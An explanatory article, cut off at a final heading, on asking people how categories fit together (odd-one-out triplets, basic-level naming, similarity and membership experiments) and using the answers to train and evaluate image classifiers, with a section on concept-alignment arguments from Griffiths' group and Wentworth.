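# Asking people how categories fit together, and using the answers to train and check image classifiers

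## Class labels, category levels and what a classifier is taught

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of a category, such as "poodle" or "pizza". Its makers collect a large set of photographs and give each one a single category name, called its class label. Instead of writing rules for recognising each category, they run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. The adjusted program is called the model.

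Many labelled photo datasets come with a concept hierarchy, which places narrower categories under broader ones, such as poodle under dog and dog under animal. Researchers use these hierarchies to train classifiers to make less absurd errors and to measure how bad an error is. The hierarchies in common use came mostly from dictionaries, biology or the people who assembled the dataset. Some researchers in psychology and machine learning instead ask people which things belong together, work out from the answers how they organise categories, and use the result to train a model or to check what one has learned.

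### One label per picture

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, write the standard training procedure as the search for the smallest value of one quantity:

(1/N) Σ L(φ(xᵢ; θ), y(Cᵢ)) + R(θ)

Here xᵢ is one of N training images and Cᵢ is its class label. The model is φ, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside it. For each image, the model outputs a probability for every class. The loss L measures how far this output is from y(Cᵢ), the label turned into numbers. R is a penalty on θ, usually added to keep the model from fitting the training images too closely.

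The formula can accommodate information about how classes relate, but the usual choices for y and L leave it out. The labels are usually "one-hot", meaning that y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the others. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one-hot labels equals −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. Suppose the picture shows a poodle. One model assigns 70% to poodle, 29% to golden retriever and 1% to truck. Another assigns 70% to poodle, 1% to golden retriever and 29% to truck. Both have a loss of −log 0.7, about 0.36, so training does not favor the model that assigns more probability to another dog than to a truck.

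The usual test score, the share of images for which the model's top answer is the given label, also treats all wrong answers alike. Bertinetto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree matters much more than mistaking a lamppost for a tree, though each counts as one error.

A classifier can still learn something about how classes relate. Poodles and golden retrievers both have fur, muzzles and four legs, so a model can use what it has learned about muzzles to recognize both. This overlap shows up in the model's representation, the list of numbers it turns an image into before naming a class. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, where the distance between two points is the model's measure of how alike two images are. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe a space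 in which two sheep lie close together and a sheep and a cake lie far apart. They also note that a model that can tell hundreds of makes of car apart may still miss that cars and airplanes are both large metal vehicles. Labels that only separate one car from another do little to teach the model this similarity.

### ImageNet and its borrowed tree

The best-known label hierarchy belongs to ImageNet, an image collection that Deng, Dong and colleagues built on WordNet (*ImageNet*, 2009). WordNet is a database of English word meanings that groups synonyms into sets, called synsets, and links the sets by relations, above all "is a". The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets and kept the links between them. One branch runs from mammal through placental, carnivore, canine, dog and working dog to husky. Another runs from vehicle through craft, watercraft, sailing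 vessel and sailboat to trimaran.

The people who helped build ImageNet judged only whether a photograph fit a name, so their answers carry no information about which names belong together. The team sent each synset's synonyms to image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm which pictures contained the object. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out that workers saw one proposed label at a time and did not know what the other classes were. Someone looking for one kind of terrier could not know that the dataset held 23 more. Workers were also told to ignore other objects in the picture. Tsipras and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the 10,000 images they re-examined contain objects from at least two classes, although each image has only one label.

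When researchers report a result "on ImageNet", they usually mean a smaller benchmark of 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, created for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers chose the classes. In the first year they picked synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118, and calls the motive for the exact choice of the 1,000 classes "not entirely clear". Throughout, the organisers allowed no class to be an ancestor of another in the WordNet tree.

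That rule depends on the tree being correct. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists pairs of classes in which one still contains the other. For example, "African elephant" and "tusker" are both classes, but an African elephant is a tusker. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) explains that WordNet puts "tusker" directly under mammal, on a separate branch from elephant, so a check for ancestors misses the overlap. The same paper corrects another WordNet error, which places the indigo bunting, a member of the cardinal family, under finch. Kisel and colleagues also found that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes with overlapping definitions. Under the flat loss, a model is penalized as much for answering "notebook" for a laptop as for answering "husky".

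The tree is also uneven. Park, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, found that the 1,000 classes range in depth from 5 to 19 levels and that 30% of them, including minivan, have more than one valid route to the top. They also found "teddy" and "conveyance" at the same depth. This unevenness affects any score that counts steps through the tree, because a step in one branch may be a much bigger jump in meaning than a step in another.

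### CIFAR-100 and the rule of five

CIFAR-100 is a smaller dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, with 600 images in each of 100 classes. Its makers, Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote the hierarchy themselves. Each image has a "fine" label, its class, and a "coarse" label, one of 20 superclasses. They intended classes in the same superclass to be similar and therefore harder to tell apart. Every superclass has exactly five classes, which explains much of the hierarchy's oddness.

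The full list appears on the dataset's page, Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. A few of its rows:

| Superclass | Classes |
|---|---|
| aquatic mammals | whale, dolphin, seal, otter, beaver |
| fish | shark, ray, trout, flatfish, aquarium fish |
| large carnivores | bear, leopard, lion, tiger, wolf |
| medium-sized mammals | fox, porcupine, possum, raccoon, skunk |
| fruit and vegetables | apples, mushrooms, oranges, pears, sweet peppers |
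| vehicles 1 | bus, train, pickup truck, motorcycle, bicycle |
| vehicles 2 | streetcar, tractor, tank, lawn-mower, rocket |

Each group holds five classes, so the ten vehicles are split into two groups, which are numbered, while the other groups have descriptive names. The streetcar is grouped with the rocket and the lawn-mower, separately from the bus and the train. The basis for grouping also varies. Fish, including sharks and trout, are more or less a biological kind, while the land mammals are divided by size and diet, which puts the wolf with the tiger and the fox with the skunk. Whales and dolphins are grouped with beavers, which is sound zoology, though a person sorting the photographs by eye might easily put the dolphin next to the shark. Krizhevsky concedes on the dataset's page that mushrooms are not fruit or vegetables and that bears are not really carnivores.

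The choice of superclasses matters little if they only serve as a rough second label. It matters more when researchers use them to judge how serious a classifier's mistakes are. Confusing a streetcar with a rocket then counts as a milder error than confusing a streetcar with a bus, because the streetcar shares a superclass with the rocket and not with the bus.

### Poodle, dog, animal

Psychologists distinguish three levels at which people can name a thing. "Dog" is the basic-level name, the everyday one that comes to mind first. "Poodle" is at the narrower, subordinate level, and "animal" is at the broader, superordinate level. The terms go back to Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s. Mueller (2020) writes in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* that people tend to say "pliers", for example, rather than "tool" or "needlenose pliers", because "pliers" is normally enough for the listener.

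ImageNet's 1,000 classes are at different category levels. Mueller observes that they include more than 100 types of dog and about as many of bird, but no class "dog" or "bird". The food classes are at the basic level, such as "pizza" and "bagel", without the more specific "pepperoni pizza" or the more general "food". The organisers did not allow any class to be an ancestor of another, so including the breeds ruled out "dog". A classifier trained on these labels therefore cannot answer "dog", as most people would. Given an unfamiliar mongrel, it returns something like "Chesapeake Bay retriever", and Mueller warns that a user may take such a specific answer to mean that the system is more precise than it is.

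In 2009, Deng and colleagues, who built ImageNet, compared it with labels from the ESP game, in which two players try to type the same word for a picture. The players' words clustered at the basic level, while ImageNet's labels were spread more widely over the category tree. The team counted this wider spread as an advantage. It probably was one for a database meant to cover most English nouns, but the advantage is less obvious for a model whose answers people have to make sense of.

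Later researchers have tried to restore the levels, but they disagree on where the basic level lies. Park and colleagues reduced ImageNet to 505 fine classes, grouped under 127 subordinate and 20 basic classes. They used suggestions from ChatGPT and reviewed every decision manually. Their basic level includes both "dog" and "vehicle", although psychologists would normally count "vehicle" as superordinate and "car" as basic. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes using GPT-4 to sort all 1,000 classes into 61 "basic-level" categories. Part of the difference between 20 and 61 comes from the classes that Park and colleagues dropped. Both projects used a language model to help define the basic level, which is a claim about how people name things.

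### Four things that "hierarchy" can mean

Papers on this subject use one word for at least four different structures, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

A hierarchy may be a **taxonomy** that experts wrote. WordNet is a lexical taxonomy, compiled from relations between word meanings. The species dataset iNaturalist, which Bertinetto and colleagues use alongside ImageNet, is organized around a biological taxonomy. Lexical and biological taxonomies can conflict, as they do for the indigo bunting.

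It may be an ordering by **visual resemblance**, meaning how alike things look in shape, colour and texture. Sharks and dolphins are close on this measure, although they are only distantly related.

It may be **people's everyday grouping**, the arrangement that someone without special training would produce or recognise. Mueller, summarising fifty years of experiments, notes that people do not keep to strict hierarchies, but also group things by use or by rule and make up categories on the spot, such as things to take on a camping trip. A concept hierarchy built from people's answers (an elicited hierarchy) therefore simplifies what they know.

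Finally, the hierarchy may be the structure **inside a trained model**. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) extract this structure as a tree in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*. They average a model's representations of each class's training images to get one point per class. They then repeatedly merge the two closest points into a parent, placed at the average of its children, until a single tree remains. They name each parent with the WordNet term whose representation is nearest. For ten everyday classes, the tree from the image side of a model called SigLIP put bird and deer under the same parent, and the nearest available term for that parent was "avifaunal", meaning "of birds".

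The same study shows how easily the senses are confused. Schwalbe and colleagues examined 13 vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and have a separate part, or encoder, for each. The image encoders were better at telling classes apart, while the text encoders produced trees that better match what the paper calls human taxonomies. Those taxonomies are SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO, large catalogues of general knowledge in a form that computers can process. The catalogues are based on human work, but a tree that matches one of them may not match the groups that ordinary people would form. Checking that takes data from ordinary people.

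### From a question to a model

In the complete process, researchers ask people about the categories, build a hierarchy from the answers, and use it to train or test a classifier.

A simple way to ask people how categories fit together is the odd-one-out triplet, in which a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. The person doesn't have to name a category or know any biology. A model can take the same test if one computes which two of its three representations are closest together. Lampinen and Greff show a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, which implies that they see the fox and the cat as the most similar pair, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

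Few projects cover all three links. Much work on hierarchical classifiers starts at the last link, with an existing label hierarchy. The concept bottleneck paper uses CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses as the dataset supplies them. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) takes ImageNet's broader categories from WordNet and, where a dataset has no hierarchy, uses ChatGPT to propose one for the researchers to check. The project that Lampinen and Greff describe starts with millions of odd-one-out judgements from people, but it skips the middle link. It uses the judgements to train the model further (fine-tuning) without first building a tree from them. The model's representations still shifted along the three levels. For example, the representations of two dogs of the same breed moved closer together, while those of an owl and a truck moved further apart.

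## The theoretical case for matching a model's concepts to people's

Collecting millions of odd-one-out answers and fine-tuning a vision model on them is a lot of work, and the most developed justification for it comes from the Princeton psychologist Thomas Griffiths and colleagues. Their argument is about AI systems in general, and mostly about human values. Their two papers on concept alignment don't include a concept hierarchy or a newly trained classifier, so they are much more relevant to why researchers would ask people about categories than to how they would use the answers.

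### Concepts before values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument informally. Value alignment is the aim of building AI systems that act in line with what people value, and the argument's premise is that what people value depends on the concepts they have. A young child who watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one will believe that the tall glass has more juice. The child and the adult may both want fair shares and still disagree about who got less, because the child does not yet have the concept of volume.

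The next premise is that anyone who interprets a person's words or behaviour through different concepts will draw wrong conclusions about what that person wants, even if both use the same words. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The pointing fits whether the word means a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Rane and colleagues see the same risk in a model that applies the label "wolf" based on snow in the background of wolf photographs. They conclude that AI developers have to align concepts before they can align values.

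The wolf case only weakly supports asking people how categories fit together, because the model had failed to pick out wolves at all. Training it on photographs of wolves without snow might have fixed that.

### Inferring what Alice wants

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turn the argument into mathematics, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and a program learns to behave so as to collect as much of it as possible. The inverse method starts from behaviour and works out which reward would explain it. An inferred reward is useful because it carries over to new situations: an observer who has noticed at home that someone dislikes spinach can predict what they will avoid in a restaurant.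 The calculation is

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

Here ζ is the recorded behaviour and R is a candidate reward. P(R) is how plausible that reward seemed beforehand, and P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with that reward would behave this way. To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer normally assumes that the person plans well, apart from random slips, and knows what each action leads to. The paper writes this knowledge as T.

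People often plan with a simplified picture of the world, which the paper calls a construal. For example, a pedestrian may stand in a bike lane because they are unaware of it. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows about the lane will conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

The paper's longer example is about Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. To see how badly an observer can misread her, suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice makes three trips. On two, the bakery is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. Suppose also that people choose in line with their preferences and beliefs 95% of the time.

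| Alice prefers | Knows the building is open | Probability of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| bakery | yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 |
| bakery | no | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| fast food | yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |
| fast food | no | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |

An observer who takes Alice's knowledge for granted compares only the two "yes" rows, and puts the chance that she prefers the bakery at 5%. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely puts it at about 90%. The four-row calculation is the joint inference that the paper proposes:

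P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

T̃ stands for the consequences as the person construes them, which may differ from the true T.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods in grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood for buildings, and lighter squares called notches marked where a walker could pass through. One simulated walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, so it reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. When the walkers accounted for the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

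The paper also gives an upper limit on the difference in performance between a program that models the construal and one that does not:

difference ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

|R|max is the size of the largest possible reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The multiplier is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding could be very costly for a system that plans far ahead. This is only a ceiling, and for a misunderstanding as complete as Alice's it is too high to be informative. The mismatch then takes its maximum value of 2, so with γ at 0.9 the ceiling is 180 times the largest reward. No two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20 times the largest reward at that setting.

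### What 100 people inferred

The same paper reports an experiment in which 100 people watched replays of the walkers' routes. For each walker, participants answered true or false to whether the walker realised that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. On the preference question, 99% were right about the walker who preferred pink and understood notches, and 98% were right about each of the two who preferred yellow. For the walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches, 70% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

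People's average answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's and at 0.757 with the standard program's. Each correlation rests on only four data points, one per walker, so the comparison is fragile. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and would each head for the preferred goal if it seemed reachable. Most people can evidently use that information once they have it, but the experiment did not test whether they would think of it unprompted.

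### A prerequisite, or just a help?

The formal model supports less than the paper's title claims. The successful program infers Alice's concepts and preferences together, so concepts do not strictly come first. The program also does not adopt her concepts, since it represents the building as open and separately represents her belief that it is not. The goal in the 2024 position paper is instead AI that understands the world "in terms of the same concepts humans use". Fine-tuning a classifier on people's similarity judgements is an attempt to share concepts in this way, and the Alice result does not directly support it.

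Joint inference also depends on assumptions that the observer cannot learn by watching. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable account of how the person plans. Alice's route fits a competent planner who wants coffee and a perfectly incompetent one who is trying to avoid it equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd explanations, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way, are simpler still. Rane and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that walkers plan well and that notches are the only thing they can miss, but acknowledge that real settings have countless more features.

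One good reason to ask people about their concepts directly is that an odd-one-out answer reveals something about how a person groups things without the researcher having to guess the person's goals at the same time. The researcher still has to assume that the person understood the question and answered sincerely. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, tried this with a robot arm. They showed people three movements and asked which two were most similar, which is equivalent to asking for the odd one out. They trained a representation on the answers, without building a tree first, and then used it to learn each person's preferences.

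Ten people, most with a technical background, answered 100 similarity questions each. The representation trained on their answers was about twice as good as an untrained one at recovering the two features that mattered, the arm's distance from the table and from a laptop. It also predicted preferences better, even for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out. But the researchers had described the two features to participants in advance, and they concede that they almost "engineered" the representation they were looking for.

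Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, make a more modest claim, that human-like representations are "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values. Their reasoning is that a learner judges a new case by its similarity to known ones. In their simplest case, a learner knows people's scores y₁ and y₂ for two actions and predicts the score of a third as

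c · (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

where c is the new action's similarity to each known action and d is the similarity of the known actions to each other. Say both known actions are thefts with a score of −1, and d is 0.6. A learner that sees the new action as similar to them (c = 0.8) predicts −1. A learner that sees little similarity (c = 0.2) predicts −0.25, and has much less reason to avoid something that people consider just as bad.

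Wynn and colleagues tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, which people rated for ten qualities, including morality. Learning programs that used similarities from various language models received feedback on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25. In general, the closer a language model's similarities were to people's, the better the program chose. One exception was the difficulty of an action, for which human-like similarities brought no significant benefit on new actions. In a control test that scored each action by the number of characters in its description, human similarities were not the best choice. Matching people therefore helps a learner predict a quality when things people see as similar also tend to be alike in that quality, but there is no reason to expect it to help with everything.

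### If capable learners converge anyway

Asking people would matter less if a good enough model arrived at their concepts by itself. The alignment researcher John Wentworth works on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that a wide variety of minds will learn much the same concepts from the same environment. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth illustrates it with a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly wipe out almost all information about their earlier positions and speeds. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to summarise the gas in these terms.

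In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth expects the hypothesis to hold more or less, but gives only about a 10% chance that rewarding models in the obvious ways will then make them pursue what people want. One reason is that human raters make systematic errors, which a model trained on their ratings learns too. The plan also involves finding the right concept inside a network and checking that it is the one people mean. That check needs an accurate account of the human concept as well as the network's, so elicitation is useful even if the hypothesis holds. In the same post, Wentworth warns researchers against choosing categories for their own convenience, because the subject matter determines which divisions work. CIFAR-100's rule of five classes per superclass is a good example of such a choice.

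Others doubt the hypothesis itself. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejects it and expects AI systems to use concepts alien to ours, at least where it matters. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* accepts that some abstractions are natural but excludes those that depend on having a human kind of mind, such as love, humour and probably consciousness.

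Dogs and trees are probably the easy case, since each has many features that occur together and that a camera can record. "Vegetable", "pet" and "toy" are harder, because they depend on what people do with things. If the hypothesis is only partly right, questions about such superordinate categories are more useful than questions about basic-level ones. A classifier also lacks people's environment, since it learns from labelled photographs and has no experience of eating or using what they show. Researchers can measure how closely vision models match people's similarity judgments in practice, and the models that grouped the fox with the starfish did not yet match them.

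*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes concept alignment as passing on a small "seed" that grows into the intended concept when both sides share a world. On that view, people may need to answer only a few questions where a model's experience overlaps with theirs, and far more where it does not.

### What looks like a tree and what is one

Even a perfect copy of people's categories might be the wrong target. *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post on an alignment forum, considers a person deciding which objects are trees. The person follows some mental procedure that gives the wrong answer when a fake tree is good enough. A model that learns to predict the person's answers learns this procedure, errors included, because the errors help predict the answers. Nothing in this training pushes the model to learn which objects are actually trees. *The Pointers Problem* describes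 a related difficulty with asking people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People who would care very much about a genocide will overlook it if the pictures don't draw attention to it.

The post suggests that "actually a tree" might mean whatever the person would conclude after learning more by methods they accept, such as studying a biology textbook, though it concedes that this process may never settle. A better outcome is also possible, in which the real category is useful enough that the model learns it anyway. One commenter replies that the foolable concept may be good enough for systems that don't push it to extremes, and the post's author finds this plausible.

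As a rough test, the textbook idea suggests copying a human mistake only if people would still make it after learning more. Someone who groups the dolphin with the shark as a fellow fish would probably change the answer on learning that dolphins breathe air and nurse their young, whereas someone who groups the streetcar with the bus would keep that answer even after a course in engineering. If people were asked only about appearance, though, the dolphin answer was not a mistake, so researchers need to know which question people thought they were answering.

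Sometimes a system needs to represent both what is true and what people mistakenly believe, as the program watching Alice did. An app that identifies mushrooms should store the facts that death caps are deadly and that beginners mistake them for edible mushrooms.

### Whose categories

People also disagree with one another. In their 2024 position paper, Rane and colleagues propose to hold AI to the understanding expected of "a reasonable human agent". Psychologists would establish this understanding by experiment, and might find, for example, that most people think of a red, sweet apple and many others of a green one. Rane and colleagues accept that someone from a region without apples would not share this understanding, and rely on conversation to sort out such differences. They want a democratic process open to everyone for disputes about values. They do not say who decides when reasonable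 people organise the same objects differently.

Researchers often average people's answers. Wynn and colleagues averaged ratings from 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States for each value. They suspect that individual differences explain the exception for difficulty, since how hard an action is depends on who has to do it. Averaging makes sense when people broadly agree and their answers are noisy, but it works badly when they disagree consistently. If botanists always put the tomato with fruit and cooks always put it with vegetables, the average is a tree that neither group would draw. Psychological experiments could measure how common such splits are.

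*Alignment Games* (2026) treats a conceptual mismatch as relative to the task, and as something the person and the system repair while working together, rather than assuming a single structure for everyone. An ordinary classifier cannot repair mismatches this way, but its makers can store several hierarchies and choose one to suit the task, such as a botanist's for a field guide or a cook's for a recipe app.

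### From values to photographs

Much of the original argument does not apply to image classification. A classifier does not usually infer anyone's goals from their behaviour, because its makers supply the labels. Wynn and colleagues themselves say that, apart from concerns such as fairness, an image classifier has no clear set of values to learn beyond performing its task.

The labeling of ImageNet is one close parallel. A worker who accepted the name of one kind of terrier, without knowing that the list included other kinds, may have meant only "yes, that is a terrier". Training treats the answer as an informed choice among all 1,000 classes, much as the naive observer treats Alice's trip to the restaurant as an informed choice between two places for coffee.

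The argument from similarity carries over more fully, since the scores in the formula don't have to be moral ones and could instead record whether something is a vehicle. A model whose similarities match people's should then need fewer examples to learn the broad categories that people use. Judging by the character-counting test, the benefit may not extend to distinctions that most people never make, such as those between ImageNet's 120 dog breeds.

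Judging how bad an error is involves values, and here a hierarchy can mislead. Rane and colleagues list several failures, including a Facebook system that labeled a video of Black men "primates". Humans are primates, so a score that counts steps through a biological tree would treat this as a small error. A tree built from odd-one-out answers might do the same, because people could well judge a human and an ape more alike than either is to a truck. Neither tree measures how insulting the label is, so researchers who want a classifier to avoid such errors have to ask people about harm as well as similarity.

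## Psychological experiments on how people group things

If people have something like a tree of categories in their heads, researchers can recover it by asking enough questions, but otherwise the hierarchy they elicit is partly the researchers' own invention. Psychologists have studied how people organize categories since the 1970s, usually by giving students words or pictures to list, sort, rate or name. These experiments only ask people about categories, and none of them trains or tests a classifier.

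### The level people start from

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, set out to explain why people call a thing a chair when "furniture" and "kitchen chair" are equally true. Their explanation is that features come in bundles. Creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur, so a category drawn around such a bundle lets a person predict a lot from a little. The paper puts this in terms of cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to category C given that it has feature f. A category's total is the sum over the features that its members have in common:

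V(C) = Σ P(C | f)

A middle level can score highest, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose 70% of things with a seat are chairs, as are 60% of things with a back and 50% of things that hold one person. Adding these gives chair a score of 1.8. If a third of those chairs are kitchen chairs, the same three features contribute only 0.6 to the score for kitchen chair. A feature of its own, such as matching the kitchen table, might add 0.8, for a total of 1.4. Furniture might score only 0.4, because pieces of furniture have little in common beyond their place in the home.

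To count common features, the team gave 200 students 90 seconds per name to list the attributes of things such as tools, hammers and claw hammers. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven other students then corrected the lists. In the results below, the figures for the middle and narrow names are averages over several items.

| Example | Broad name | Middle name | Narrow name |
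|---|---|---|---|
| furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| clothing, pants, Levis | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| tree, oak, white oak | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For household objects, the count rises sharply from the broad name to the middle one, then only a little after that. The last two rows surprised the team, because anthropologists' work on plant names had led them to expect that "oak" and "sparrow" would be basic. The students had almost as much to say about trees and birds in general as about oaks and sparrows, so the basic level for them was "tree" and "bird".

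The team found evidence for the same level in other tasks. When students described the movements they make when using an object, they agreed on about 12 for a type of furniture such as a chair, but on only one for furniture in general. The team also averaged pairs of object outlines. Students could name the object 78% of the time when both outlines came from the same basic category, such as two chairs. When the outlines came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a bed, students could not tell that the result was furniture unless they recognised one of the originals. Students took an average of 535 milliseconds to confirm that a picture matched a basic-level name, compared with 591 for a broader name and 659 for a narrower one. When asked to name pictures, they gave the basic-level name in nearly 99% of about 1,600 answers.

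In the experiment most like an odd-one-out triplet, Rosch and colleagues showed children three pictures and asked for "the two that are alike, that are the same kind of thing". When two of the pictures showed cats and the third a car, three-year-olds paired the cats 99% of the time. When the pictures showed a cat, a fish and a car, they paired the animals only 55% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Four-year-olds did so 96% of the time. These figures are rough because only ten children of each age took each version. The children often sorted correctly without being able to name the category.

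These results establish that people prefer one level within a tree of categories. They are much weaker evidence that people's knowledge forms a tree, because Rosch and colleagues chose objects that fit neatly into one. They kept an object only if five judges all gave it the same single parent, and they left out food because it cuts across too many other categories. ImageNet's makers applied no such filter and included foods such as pizzas and bagels.

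### Similarity that shifts with the question

In a tree, the distance between two categories is fixed and is the same in both directions. Tversky, in *Features of Similarity* (1977), proposed that people compare lists of features instead:

s(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

A and B are the features of items a and b, and f measures how much a set of features stands out. The first term increases similarity for features that both items have, and the other two decrease it for features that only one has. The terms are weighted by θ, α and β. Tversky expected people to attend more to a when they judge how similar a is to b, which makes α larger than β. Similarity should then be higher when the less prominent item comes first.

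In Tversky's experiments, Israeli students' judgments of similarity depended on which country came first. Of 69 students who chose between two sentences, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair swapped between the groups. On average, the ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. Tversky still regarded symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings.

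People also weight features differently when the question is about difference. In one group, 67% of students judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while in another group, 70% judged the two Germanys more *different*. The students knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more features that the two countries shared and more that set them apart. So asking for the most similar pair in a triplet may get a different answer from asking for the odd one out, particularly when people know much more about some of the items than about others.

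In another experiment, students picked the country most similar to Austria from a list of three. When the list was Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features that define those groups. Sweden and Norway form a Nordic group, so Austria is grouped with Hungary.

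A more mundane explanation is that similar options split the vote. Norway took 26% of the choices, presumably at Sweden's expense. If everyone who chose Norway had otherwise chosen Sweden, Sweden's share would have dropped only from 49% to 40%. Evers and Lakens repeated the work in 2014 and found an average effect of 4.75%, compared with Tversky's 9% for countries. After they removed the vote-splitting, only 0.41% remained, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

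Context can also make similarity judgements circular. *Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) found that people reliably judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No set of fixed distances, whether from a tree or from a model's representation, can reproduce that pattern. Murphy and Medin had already concluded in 1985 that there is "no unique answer" to how similar one object is to another. Researchers can average over many contexts or build a model that includes the context, but a judgement on a single triplet always reflects the third item as well as the similarity of the other two.

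### A mirror, but not furniture

Membership questions seem safer than similarity questions. If categories form a tree, anyone who accepts that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture must also accept that a car seat is furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested whether people's judgments follow this rule. Twenty students judged whether each of 80 objects belonged to a middle category such as chair, bed or lamp, whether the middle category was furniture, and whether the object itself was furniture.

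Half of the students said that a car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but that a car seat is not furniture. Among the cases where a student had accepted the middle category, such as chairs, as furniture, 22% followed this pattern. In a second experiment, with 22 students and eight broad categories including tools, pets and sports, the figure was 21%. All 17 students who counted birds as pets said that a vulture is a bird but not a pet. All 15 who counted mirrors as furniture said that a car's wing mirror is a mirror but not furniture. This last case could arise with an image classifier, because ImageNet has a class called "car mirror".

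Hampton chose the objects to produce such answers, so the percentages do not measure how common these answers are in general. Students tended to make the same exceptions, and they did not change their minds when they judged the middle categories again after seeing the awkward examples, so the answers were not careless mistakes. Hampton concluded that people understand "chairs are furniture" as "chairs are typically furniture".

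Hampton examined the 44 objects on which students were most divided and found that words with two senses could explain no more than about half of them. A rocky ledge, for example, is a "shelf" only in a loose sense. If the two senses were the explanation, some students should have kept to the strict one and denied that the ledge is a shelf, so Hampton looked for this pattern in the answers.

A path question asks whether one category falls anywhere under another, as in "Is a car seat a type of furniture?" Researchers who collect such answers can save a lot of effort by filling in those that seem to follow from earlier answers. But for borderline members of a category, the filled-in answer may be one that hardly anybody would give.

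### Facts that get lost on the way down

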